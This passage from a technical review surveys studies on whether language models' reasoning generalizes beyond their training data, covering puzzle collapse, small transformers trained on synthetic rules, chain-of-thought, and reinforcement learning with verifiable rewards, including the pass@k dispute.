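Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested execution more directly in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a rule for choosing which disk to move at each step, and asked for the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They also labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorized solution would be wrong. Accuracy still collapsed as $c$ grew. The models didn't have to discover anything, so difficulty in carrying out a known rule is enough to produce a collapse like the one Apple reported.

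Raju and Netrapalli found that $p^T$ describes such results poorly. They propose that small errors in a model's attention mechanism, which selects the relevant parts of the text at each step, build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate $r$, and a number $q$ that reflects how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. When $q=2$, it reduces to

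$$\text{accuracy}=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

With $r=0.0001$, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If errors were independent and accuracy were also 63% at length 100, it would be 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. When noise accumulates, accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then falls faster, which looks even more like a sudden loss of ability.

The formula fitted most of the eight tasks well, but a good fit doesn't prove that attention noise is the cause. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and worked only after the researchers told the model which algorithm to use. They suspect that the model had used different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, it failed on long sums partly because it lacked one consistent procedure.

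Shojaee and colleagues offer another argument against accumulated error as the explanation for the failures. They set R1's temperature to zero, which makes it always write the most probable next token, and its accuracy still collapsed. This removes the random choice between tokens, but R1 can still make mistakes because the most probable token can be wrong. At eight disks, R1 did worse with the temperature at zero, and its accuracy fell from 18% to near zero.

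### Later models on the same puzzles

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's, at increasing levels of difficulty. The models had to write out their solutions in full, without running code. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Both stayed reliable on River Crossing at levels where the other models often failed, and GPT-5 Pro solved Checker Jumping at higher levels than any other model. But GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the one model that Apple had also tested, generally began to fail at much lower levels than GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

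The point of collapse has therefore moved, by different amounts on different puzzles. Utsho and colleagues still conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics, because they expect a heuristic to fail abruptly and a real algorithm to fail gradually. But they note that their formula $p^L$, for a solution of length $L$, also produces a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, so abrupt failure alone can't support their conclusion. They also count an answer as a collapse if it is incomplete when the token budget runs out, so part of Lawsen's first objection still applies.

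The change is larger on Blocks World, where R1 had scored only 44% with four blocks and zero with 30. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro produced a valid 666-step plan for a puzzle that needs at least that many steps. On another puzzle, it found the shortest plan, with 188 steps, while LAMA, an established planning program, needed 284. Gemini was less reliable when the puzzles were presented as graphs, and some of those plans were invalid.

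## Small models trained on data the experimenters know completely

Experimenters can avoid disputes over whether a test problem was new to a model by training one themselves, from random starting parameters, on examples that a program generates. They then know exactly which rules, lengths and combinations the training data contains. They can also change one property of the data, train again and compare the results, which would cost too much with a leading model. But the models are small and the tasks artificial, so the results may not hold for models trained on ordinary text.

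The best-known study of this kind reported that its models failed almost completely outside the training distribution. Three studies from 2026 reported success under certain conditions, and differences in training data explain much of the contrast.

### Two rules for changing letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data, and so stops working as problems become less like that data. To test this, they trained models of between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters on two rules for changing short strings of letters. Rule F1 moves every letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Rule F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end.

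Each problem gives a string and two rules to apply in order. For the string APPL, F1 changes A to N, P to C and L to Y, which gives NCCY. F2 then moves the N to the end, which gives CCYN. The training examples include the intermediate string, so the model learns to write NCCY before its answer.

The models got the whole output right every time when the test used the same pairs of rules as the training data. They got 0.01% of outputs right when both rules were in the training data but the pair was new, and none right when the test included a rule absent from training. The table separates the written step from the final answer.

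| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Written step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |

In one example, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then applied F2 instead of F1 and answered HFCU. The correct answer was HUSP.

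Even the 0.01% accuracy was probably due to luck. Zhao and colleagues traced some correct answers to strings such as ANAN, which both rules turn into NANA, so a model that applies the wrong rule still gets the right answer. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (about 0.006%) have this property.

The last two rows of the table show the opposite pattern. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a model that always applies them in the order it learned gets the right answer by the wrong steps. When the researchers replaced F1 with a rule that reverses the string, so that the order mattered, the correct answers disappeared.

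The models generalized just as poorly to new lengths. After training on four-letter strings, they scored 100% on four letters and 0% on two, three, five or six. Given the five-letter string IGLLQ, one model answered with four letters. Models trained on problems that all had the same number of steps also failed when that number changed. The researchers also inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the prompt, and accuracy fell as the noise increased. Some of these altered prompts may not have a clear answer, since F1 moves letters along the alphabet and a meaningless symbol has no place in it.

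### What the models could have learned

Any solver would score zero on some of these tests. If F1 never appears in training, a solver can't learn from the data that it means moving letters 13 places, and the prompt doesn't explain it. Wu and colleagues at least stated the changed rule in their counterfactual tasks.

The tests with new pairs of familiar rules are fairer, because the model was trained on each rule in both positions. But those training sets also fit a shortcut. In the first row of the table, every training problem that begins with F2 continues with F1, so a model can ignore the second label whenever the first is F2 and still make no errors in training. Only F2 F2 problems would reveal the mistake, and the experimenters left them out of the training data. The results are good evidence that training with written steps doesn't by itself lead a model to learn the general rule rather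 than a shortcut. They are weaker evidence that the model couldn't learn the general rule, because training data with only two rules and three pairs did little to favor it over the shortcut.

A follow-up experiment supports this reading. When the researchers trained the model further on data in which about 0.015% of the problems were of the missing kind, it quickly learned to solve the rest. Zhao and colleagues describe such training as a patch that slightly enlarges the training distribution. But so few examples can't cover every possible string, so the model must have been reusing most of what it had already learned.

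They also offer a mathematical bound. Let $B$ be the largest possible loss, $n$ the number of training examples, and $\Delta$ the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any set of examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the training examples. If no test problem could have appeared in training, as with a new pair of rules, then $\Delta=1$ and the right-hand side is at least $2B$, twice the largest loss that is possible at all. The bound therefore allows the failures in these experiments but doesn't predict them, and it would also allow perfect scores.

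### The objection about size

Goedecke objected in a blog post that "the model is just too small" and that the task is computation rather than reasoning, because it never requires a choice between options. Each letter problem has one fixed series of steps, while reasoning models often write "wait" and try something else.

Zhao and colleagues have since answered part of the first objection. They found the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch. They then fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on the letter problems. Both scored 100% on familiar pairs of rules. On new pairs of familiar rules, LLaMA scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both scored 0% on one-step problems and below 1% on three-step ones.

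These results show that a large model can become as rigid as a small one after enough narrow training. The training here used 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about three million examples in a single format. The results don't show how the same models would do without special training if someone explained F1 and F2 in words, which is closer to how people use them. The researchers also acknowledge that their letter problems may not capture the variety of natural language, where brittleness may take subtler forms.

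The objection about computation is less convincing as a defence of the models, because adding in base 9 and moving disks in the Tower of Hanoi are also fixed procedures, and people have cited success at such tasks as evidence of reasoning. But the objection is right that the experiment leaves out checking. The training examples contained none, and a model that can check its work might notice that it has applied the wrong rule.

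### Following a chain for a reward

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, small models learned a task from short examples and then solved much longer ones. The model gets a starting point and a shuffled list of links that form two separate chains of equal length, and it must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. With the links 5→2, 8→1, 2→7 and 1→4 and the starting point 5, the model should write 2 and then 7. It sees no worked solutions and is trained by reinforcement learning, in this case by attempting problems and getting a reward only when the last point it writes is the correct end.

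The researchers first prove that a model with a fixed number of layers can't solve every version of this task without intermediate steps, unless a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is false. Their main results concern a simplified single-layer model that starts with a slight bias toward moving forward along the chain. Let $n$ be the length of each chain.

- If a fixed share $c$ of the training problems start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to step forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, after training time of order $n^2/(c\varepsilon^2)$. It then does so from any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training. (The proof also requires the other training problems to be long, which the researchers think is unnecessary.)
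- If every training problem needs at least some fixed fraction of $n$ steps, the model hardly changes until training time reaches the order of $e^{\kappa n}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant.

The difference arises because an untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated point in the graph. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so its reward no longer depends on whether its earlier steps were good. If it avoids a jump 80% of the time at each step, it completes three steps without one about 51% of the time, but 30 steps only about 0.12% of the time. Good steps therefore lead to rewards fairly often on short problems, but on long ones the reward is almost pure chance and the training program has nothing to reinforce.

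The researchers tested the prediction without most of the simplifying assumptions. They trained a model on chains of 12 points, using only problems that needed at most four steps. It then solved every problem in tests of up to 8 and up to 11 steps, moving one link at a time. A model trained on problems of every length did slightly worse, getting 99.3% right and taking the direct route on only 94.2%.

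The model clearly learned a general procedure, but the setting made one easier to learn. The next step depends only on the current point and the list of links, and the model has no information about the order of the tokens, so its eleventh step looks much like its first. The points also have random labels in each problem, so even the short problems could show the model every possible link. The test differed from training in how many times the model had to repeat a familiar step.

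A less artificial task also showed the need for simple examples. The researchers took a model with 100 million parameters, trained only on generated arithmetic problems with up to about ten operations, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. They then tested it on problems with 20 operations, giving it 128 attempts at each and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. When the reinforcement learning used only 20-operation problems, the model solved 43.2%. It solved 84.8% after training on a mixture of problems with 10 to 20 operations, and 78.7% when the mixture stopped at 17.

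Greater variety doesn't explain this, because the contrast also appeared when both training sets had four levels of difficulty. The model solved 80.2% after training on 10, 13, 17 and 20 operations, but 48.2% after training on 17, 18, 19 and 20. A pretrained model with 3 billion parameters showed a similar contrast on a related task. The researchers note that training only on very simple problems also failed, so short examples aren't always enough, despite the success with four-step chains.

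### Brackets and written steps

Reinforcement learning leaves a model to find its own steps. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, a study of bracket sequences, instead compares models trained only on answers with models also trained on written steps. With about one million parameters each, the models were small enough for the researchers to do more than 1,700 training runs.

In one task, the model gets a correctly nested sequence of brackets and must give the opening brackets on the path to the most deeply nested pair. For `([{}])()`, the answer is `([{`. Each written step removes the shallowest empty pair, until only the path is left. In this example, the only step removes the final `()`. In the other task, the model must find the largest group of neighbouring empty pairs that share the same surrounding pair.

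A model trained on answers alone, using sequences of 32 pairs with a depth of exactly 16, got 99.8% of new sequences of that kind right. It got 34.9% right when the length changed and none when the depth changed. The researchers then trained on a range of depths, or of group sizes for the second task, and tested on values they had held out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on those values, averaged over ten runs.

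| Held-out values | Deepest path, answers only | Deepest path, with steps | Largest group, answers only | Largest group, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 98.5 | 98.8 | 88.4 | 97.7 |
| Middle of the range | 80.5 | 98.0 | 85.8 | 97.1 |
| Highest | 50.9 | 66.7 | 23.9 | 62.2 |
| Lowest | 39.6 | 21.6 | 43.9 | 41.0 |

Models trained on a range of values could handle the missing values within it, and did so much more reliably when they wrote out their steps. They still struggled with values outside the range. Writing out steps even lowered accuracy when the lowest depths were missing from training, because a shallow sequence has more pairs off the path and so required the model to write many more steps than in any training example.

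The content of the steps matters, not just the extra computation from writing more tokens. When the researchers replaced the steps with dots during training, accuracy on the deepest-path task with the middle depths held out fell to 4.3%, compared with 80.5% for models trained on answers alone.

The way a model represents position also matters. Models normally receive a number for each token's place in the text, and longer problems produce numbers that were rare or absent in training. The researchers left gaps in the numbering during training, which exposed the model to a wider range of position numbers, and randomly skipped 15% of the written steps. On the deepest-path task with randomly chosen depths held out, the two changes together raised accuracy from 59.8% to 95.4%. This suggests that the failures on five-letter strings in the study by Zhao and colleagues may partly come from unfamiliar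 position numbers. Zhao and colleagues also found that their models performed better on new lengths when they packed the training text so that its effective length varied.

### Composing single steps

The bound of Liang and colleagues, which limits the error on a long chain to a multiple of its steps' summed errors, helps explain why these studies reach such different results. It concerns a task of $T$ steps that never appears as a whole in training, although each kind of step does. Let $R_i$ be the model's average loss on step $i$ when all the earlier steps are right, $k$ the number of tokens it writes per step, and $B$ the largest possible loss. The error on the whole task then satisfies

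$$R_{\text{task}} \le \frac{Bk}{\ln 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i .$$

The factor in front of the sum grows with the number of tokens per step and not with the number of steps.

A small loss limits how often a model can make mistakes. A model that always writes its most probable token makes a mistake only if it gives the right token a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that token is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Averaged over the $k$ tokens of the step, the loss is at least $(\ln 2)/k$. A step with a small average loss therefore seldom contains a mistake, and the chance of a mistake anywhere in the chain is at most the sum of the chances for each step. For example, with hypothetical values of ten tokens per step, 20 steps and an average loss of 0.0001 on each step, the chance of a mistake is at most $(10/0.69)\times20\times0.0001$, or about 3%.

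The sum can still grow with $T$, as in the calculations for the Tower of Hanoi. But the part of the error that comes from limited training data grows more slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{T/n}$ for $n$ training examples per step, because the model uses the same parameters for every step and learns from all the examples together. If the test steps differ from the training steps, the bound gains an extra term for each step to measure the difference.

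Liang and colleagues tested these ideas on Qwen3-4B. Because the model was already pretrained, they don't know all of its training data. They fine-tuned it on five operations on strings of symbols: reversing, substituting, duplicating, removing duplicates and rotating. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model wrote out its steps.

| Training problems | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
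|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 steps | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |

Without written steps, none of these training sets gave more than 6% on nine-step problems. With written steps, a model trained on three-step problems solved 79% of nine-step problems. It made no mistakes on 99.3% of three-step problems, so a constant error rate per step would predict about 98%. The later steps of a long problem probably differ somewhat from the steps in training, perhaps because the strings or the lists of remaining operations are longer. The gap between the first two rows also suggests this, since training on every operation on its own helped much less than also training on how one step leads to the next.

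Another experiment resembles the letter study's test of new rule pairs. The researchers removed one operation from all the multi-step training problems but kept it in the single-step ones. The model still scored between 67% and 87% on nine-step problems, depending on which operation they had removed. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no success with new pairs of familiar rules, even in a larger pretrained model. Their training sets for that test had two rules instead of five and no single-step problems, so the model never had to learn what each rule does on its own.

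The two studies also differ in what the model writes. In Liang and colleagues' study, each step restates the current string and the remaining operations, so the model can find everything it needs for the next step in one place. When they removed this information from the steps, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems, but by only about one point on three-step problems. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that the format of the steps also affects generalization on simple route-planning problems with maps, though accuracy still drops when the start and the goal are farther apart than in training.

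The most important condition is therefore that the training data covers the single steps in the form they take within a longer problem. Written steps help to meet this condition if they carry the full state of the problem forward, because a new problem then breaks down into familiar pieces. A model that has to discover the steps from rewards alone also needs some problems short enough to solve by chance. Under these conditions, a problem can be out of distribution as a whole while every step in it is in-distribution. A model that solves such a problem has a procedure that works beyond its training examples, though only for problems made of steps it already knows.

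## Reasoning learned by reinforcement learning, tested outside its training tasks

The small model that learned to follow a chain of links saw no worked solutions and was rewarded only for naming the correct endpoint. Developers now train large models in a similar way, and a prominent claim of emergent reasoning concerns one of them, R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a widespread belief that rewards for correct answers lead a model to develop new ways of reasoning, such as listing possibilities, reflecting on its own work and refining an answer in stages. They trace this belief to the R1 paper. On this view, the trained model can do things that the model it started from could not.

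Researchers have tested whether this reasoning carries over to tasks outside the training, and whether the starting model already had it.

### Rewards from a program

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, choosing tokens partly at random so that the solutions differ.
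2. A program checks each solution, by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests on code. The reward $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for any other.
3. The training program gives each solution an advantage, $A_i=(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma$, where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in the above-average solutions more probable and every token in the below-average ones less probable.

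If two of five solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the training program has nothing to reinforce.

During this reinforcement learning, nobody grades the model's steps or shows it how to solve the problem. But the model has already been pretrained and often instruction-tuned, so "reward alone" describes only the last stage of its training.

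### When training on the test makes no difference

The usual check on RLVR is a held-out set from the same benchmark. *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, whose final version appeared in *Findings of ACL 2026*, measures how much such a check can reveal. The researchers trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another, the "oracle", on its test questions. They then scored both on the test questions. The Oracle Performance Gap is the oracle's score minus the other copy's score, as a share of the oracle's score:

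$$\text{OPG}=\frac{P_{\text{test-trained}}-P_{\text{train-trained}}}{P_{\text{test-trained}}}.$$

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters. The last column gives the same gap for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers or solutions. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Before | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | Gap with RL | Gap with supervised fine-tuning |
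|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05 | 34.6 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaler (competition mathematics) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.7 | 36.0 |
| HeadQA (Spanish medical exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.5 | 32.0 |

Training on the test questions gave almost no advantage over training on the separate training set. The difference also stayed small with Llama-3-8B, with another training algorithm and on three other reasoning benchmarks. The test questions therefore required nothing that the training set had not covered. As with the held-out half of MuSR, a high score shows only that the model can solve more problems of the same kind.

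Part of this result has a more favourable explanation. The oracle never saw the test answers, only whether its own attempts were right, so it had much less opportunity to memorize them than a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. One would also expect a small gap from a method that memorizes little. Some of the gain may come from practice with the format, as with other training on the test task. On HeadQA, a tenth of the training questions was enough to raise the score to 72.9%.

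The researchers then used three stress tests to look for weaknesses that the ordinary scores would miss.

The researchers also sorted MATH problems by difficulty into five levels and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The copies' average scores across all levels were nearly equal, from 78.6% to 80.1%. But the copy trained on level 5 problems beat the others on those problems by an average of 9.1 points, compared with an average lead of 2.6 points for the level 1 copy on level 1 problems. These leads partly reflect familiarity with particular problems, because each copy was tested on the same problems it was trained on.

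The researchers also conclude that training on hard problems helps with easy ones but not the reverse. They cite the copy trained on level 5, which scored 94.5% on level 1, and the copy trained on level 1, which scored only 52.0% on level 5. But the model had scored 95.5% on level 1 and 52.0% on level 5 before this training, so the contrast mainly shows that level 5 is harder. Better evidence comes from a three-billion-parameter model on separate test problems. Training on level 5 raised its level 5 score from 22.5% to 47.5%, while training on level 1 raised it only to 32.5%.

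For the distribution test, two models were trained on 2,000 problems with similar content and tested on five sets at increasing distances from the training problems, measured by comparing embeddings. The seven-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the closest set but lost 2.5 on the farthest. The smaller model gained 2.25 and lost 3.75 on the same sets. Each set had only 80 problems, so the losses amount to two or three problems, but the gains shrank steadily with distance in both models.

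Both models' accuracy fell by roughly 30 points on the third test, which uses counterfactual rules. In one problem, the model had to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing when evaluating $(3x-2)/(x-2)$ at $x=0$. Under that rule, the numerator is $3\times(0-2)=-6$ and the answer is 3. The model used the ordinary order and answered 1. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so bad problems explain little of the drop. But the researchers report no score on this set for the model before reinforcement learning, so the test doesn't show whether the training caused the weakness or just failed to remove it.

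### Harder, combined and unconventional problems

Semantic distance is a rough measure, because two problems can be about similar things but need different methods. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead generates problems from 40 templates to control which method each problem requires. It tests three kinds of generalization, named after the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's types of creativity.

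| Kind | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Find a polynomial's roots by trying a list of candidate fractions | Solve $x^5+10x^3+20x-4=0$, where that method fails |

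The last equation illustrates a change of method. Substituting $x=t-2/t$ turns $x^5+10x^3+20x$ into $t^5-32/t^5$, because the other terms cancel. With $u=t^5$, the equation becomes $u^2-4u-32=0$, so $u$ is 8 or −4, and $x=\sqrt[5]{8}-\sqrt[5]{4}$, or about 0.196. This number is irrational, so no list of candidate fractions would contain it.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by GRPO on 1,000 problems for each setting. On the exploratory tests, training on the two easiest levels also helped with harder problems. *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025), a summary for general readers by one of the researchers, gives average gains of 38 points on familiar levels and 19 on harder ones. In logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at familiar levels and reached 83% at harder ones. But on the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy stayed at 3% even when training covered every level below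 them.

Gains on compositional problems, which combine two practised skills, were much smaller, typically less than 6 points. By comparison, training raised accuracy on rotated polygons from 13% to 69% in one case. On transformative problems, accuracy often stayed at zero, and the one notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the conventional method could still solve. On unconventional matrix problems, accuracy fell from 70% before training to 40% afterwards. This fits how GRPO works, since it reinforces whatever succeeds on the training problems, which here was always the conventional method.

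### Transfer between subjects

*OMEGA* covers only mathematics. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains from reinforcement learning carry over from one subject to another. They compared 18 open models with their versions from before that training, using 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, and knowledge-based fields such as law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

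Individual models varied widely around those averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own subjects. Outside their subjects, three lost more than 20 points and one gained 24. The models also differ in their data, algorithms and starting points, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the subject.

Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of one model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. None improved significantly on the other two areas taken together. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, although it improved at programming. Among the 18 existing models, those trained only on programming also improved at mathematics, and those trained only on mathematics improved at programming. Training on either or both slightly lowered the average on knowledge-based tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest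 that gains transfer when the tasks share patterns of reasoning. Training on mathematics may also fail to help with legal and medical questions because they depend on facts it doesn't teach.

Training sometimes transfers further than these results suggest. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, presented at ICML 2026, raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on hard mathematics from 16% to 36% by training it on puzzles, without adding any mathematics problems. A problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is right. Of the 20 percentage points gained, 7 came from supervised training on puzzle solutions, 6 from ordinary reinforcement learning, and 7 from a bonus for unusual correct solutions.

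### A strategy that works in training and then disappears

Scores alone don't show why a skill fails to transfer. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) designed a task in which the model's written reasoning shows its method. The prompt contains an output and the code of a function that changes strings of digits, and the model must find several inputs that would produce that output.

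If a made-up function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5 and outputs 314, the first digit of the input must be 3 or 8, the second 1 or 6, and the third 4 or 9, so 314 and 869 are both correct. Pang and Wang use the term derivation for working backward from the output like this. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess whole strings and test them. Only 8 of the 1,000 three-digit strings work, and each wrong guess rules out only one string.

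After training on 18 functions, with outputs of four to six digits and two answers per problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got about 90% right on six unseen functions with the same settings. It used derivation 85% of the time, and therefore had a sound method that worked on new functions. When the problems asked for more answers, accuracy stayed above 80%. But it used derivation less than half the time on three harder sets: one with longer outputs, one with both longer outputs and more answers, and one with functions that change the string's length. Accuracy on the length-changing functions was 6%. In most failures, the model kept guessing strings in a loop until it ran out of tokens.

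This differs from the shortcuts in earlier sections because the model had learned a suitable method but didn't use it. Before the model had written anything about the function, Pang and Wang could predict from its internal activity, better than chance, which method it would use. This suggests that it sometimes chose a method without analysing the problem.

To remedy this, Pang and Wang used a training set in which half the problems had a single correct answer. These problems were less like the test and not clearly harder, and they left in-distribution accuracy about the same. Yet on the harder sets, the model used derivation almost twice as often and became much more accurate. Pang and Wang attribute this to guessing rarely succeeding when only one string is right, so that the rewards favour derivation more strongly. With three single-answer problems for every ordinary one, the model used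 derivation even more often but was less accurate, because it made more mistakes in its derivations.

A failure out of distribution may therefore reflect one choice of training problems and not a limit of reinforcement learning itself.

### New skills from old ones

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new skills comes from experiments designed to control what the model knew beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model what each of several invented string functions does. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had not practised, including ones with more than two functions.

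The skill also carried over to a different task, where the model could combine operations without having practised any combinations in that task, provided it already knew the individual operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. This is good evidence that the model had learned something general about combining steps, because memorized pairs of functions would not help with longer combinations or a new task.

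This result need not contradict *OMEGA*, where the model practised each skill separately and never saw a combination in training. In a blog post, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach their model to combine them either, and that it needed to practise on at least some simple combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills, while practice on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

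The same approach works on less artificial problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of existing problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. A model with four billion parameters reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems after reinforcement learning on these pairs, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

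Reward alone has not started the process in every study. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts brought no improvement unless earlier supervised training had included two-part examples, even though the model had all the separate skills. The researchers note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

A stronger test starts with a task the model can't do at all. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built DELTA, a set of programming tasks, for this purpose. One group of tasks is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots that carry strips of coloured tape. The solver writes a program from two kinds of instruction. One removes the colour at the front of the tape and branches based on that colour, and the other adds a colour at the end. The researchers invented both the programming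 language and the puzzles, so neither could have been in the pretraining data.

In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed every puzzle in 128 attempts. Over the 100 test puzzles, that comes to 12,800 failures, so its average success rate was probably below 0.03%. Ordinary GRPO got nowhere, as one would expect when every attempt earns zero. The researchers then trained it in two stages:

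1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed, so a partly correct program earned something. The model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely.
2. They switched to a reward for passing every test case. For about 450 more steps, the success rate stayed below 1%. It then climbed suddenly, and the trained model could solve all the test puzzles.

The test puzzles were new but came from the same family as the training puzzles, so the perfect score shows that the model learned an unfamiliar task but does not show that the skill extends beyond it. To test that, the researchers used a second group of tasks, in which the model writes programs to simulate bouncing balls. After training on problems with single features, such as a rotating box or gravity, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features, compared with almost none before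 training. The researchers suggest that the results were better than in *OMEGA* because a programmer can often join two pieces of code without a new idea. Accuracy was below 10% on the hardest versions of familiar problems and stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

The recipe failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never solved a puzzle. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only when those puzzles required a similar method. Sun, Cao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can either strengthen existing skills or produce new ones, depending on the rewards, the data and the difficulty of the task.

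### The pass@k dispute

Yue and colleagues argued in April 2025 that RLVR mostly makes models use their existing abilities more often. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$.

To see why the choice of $k$ matters, suppose a base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

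| | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base model solves more problems.

Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and found that the trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The base models also already assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast,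 did extend what a model could solve.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found a similar pattern in programming, where a guess would almost never pass all the tests. Dziri cites another result that supports their view, in which random or wrong rewards raised the accuracy of some Qwen models by more than 10 points. Such rewards carry no information about how to solve a problem, so the models must already have had the ability.

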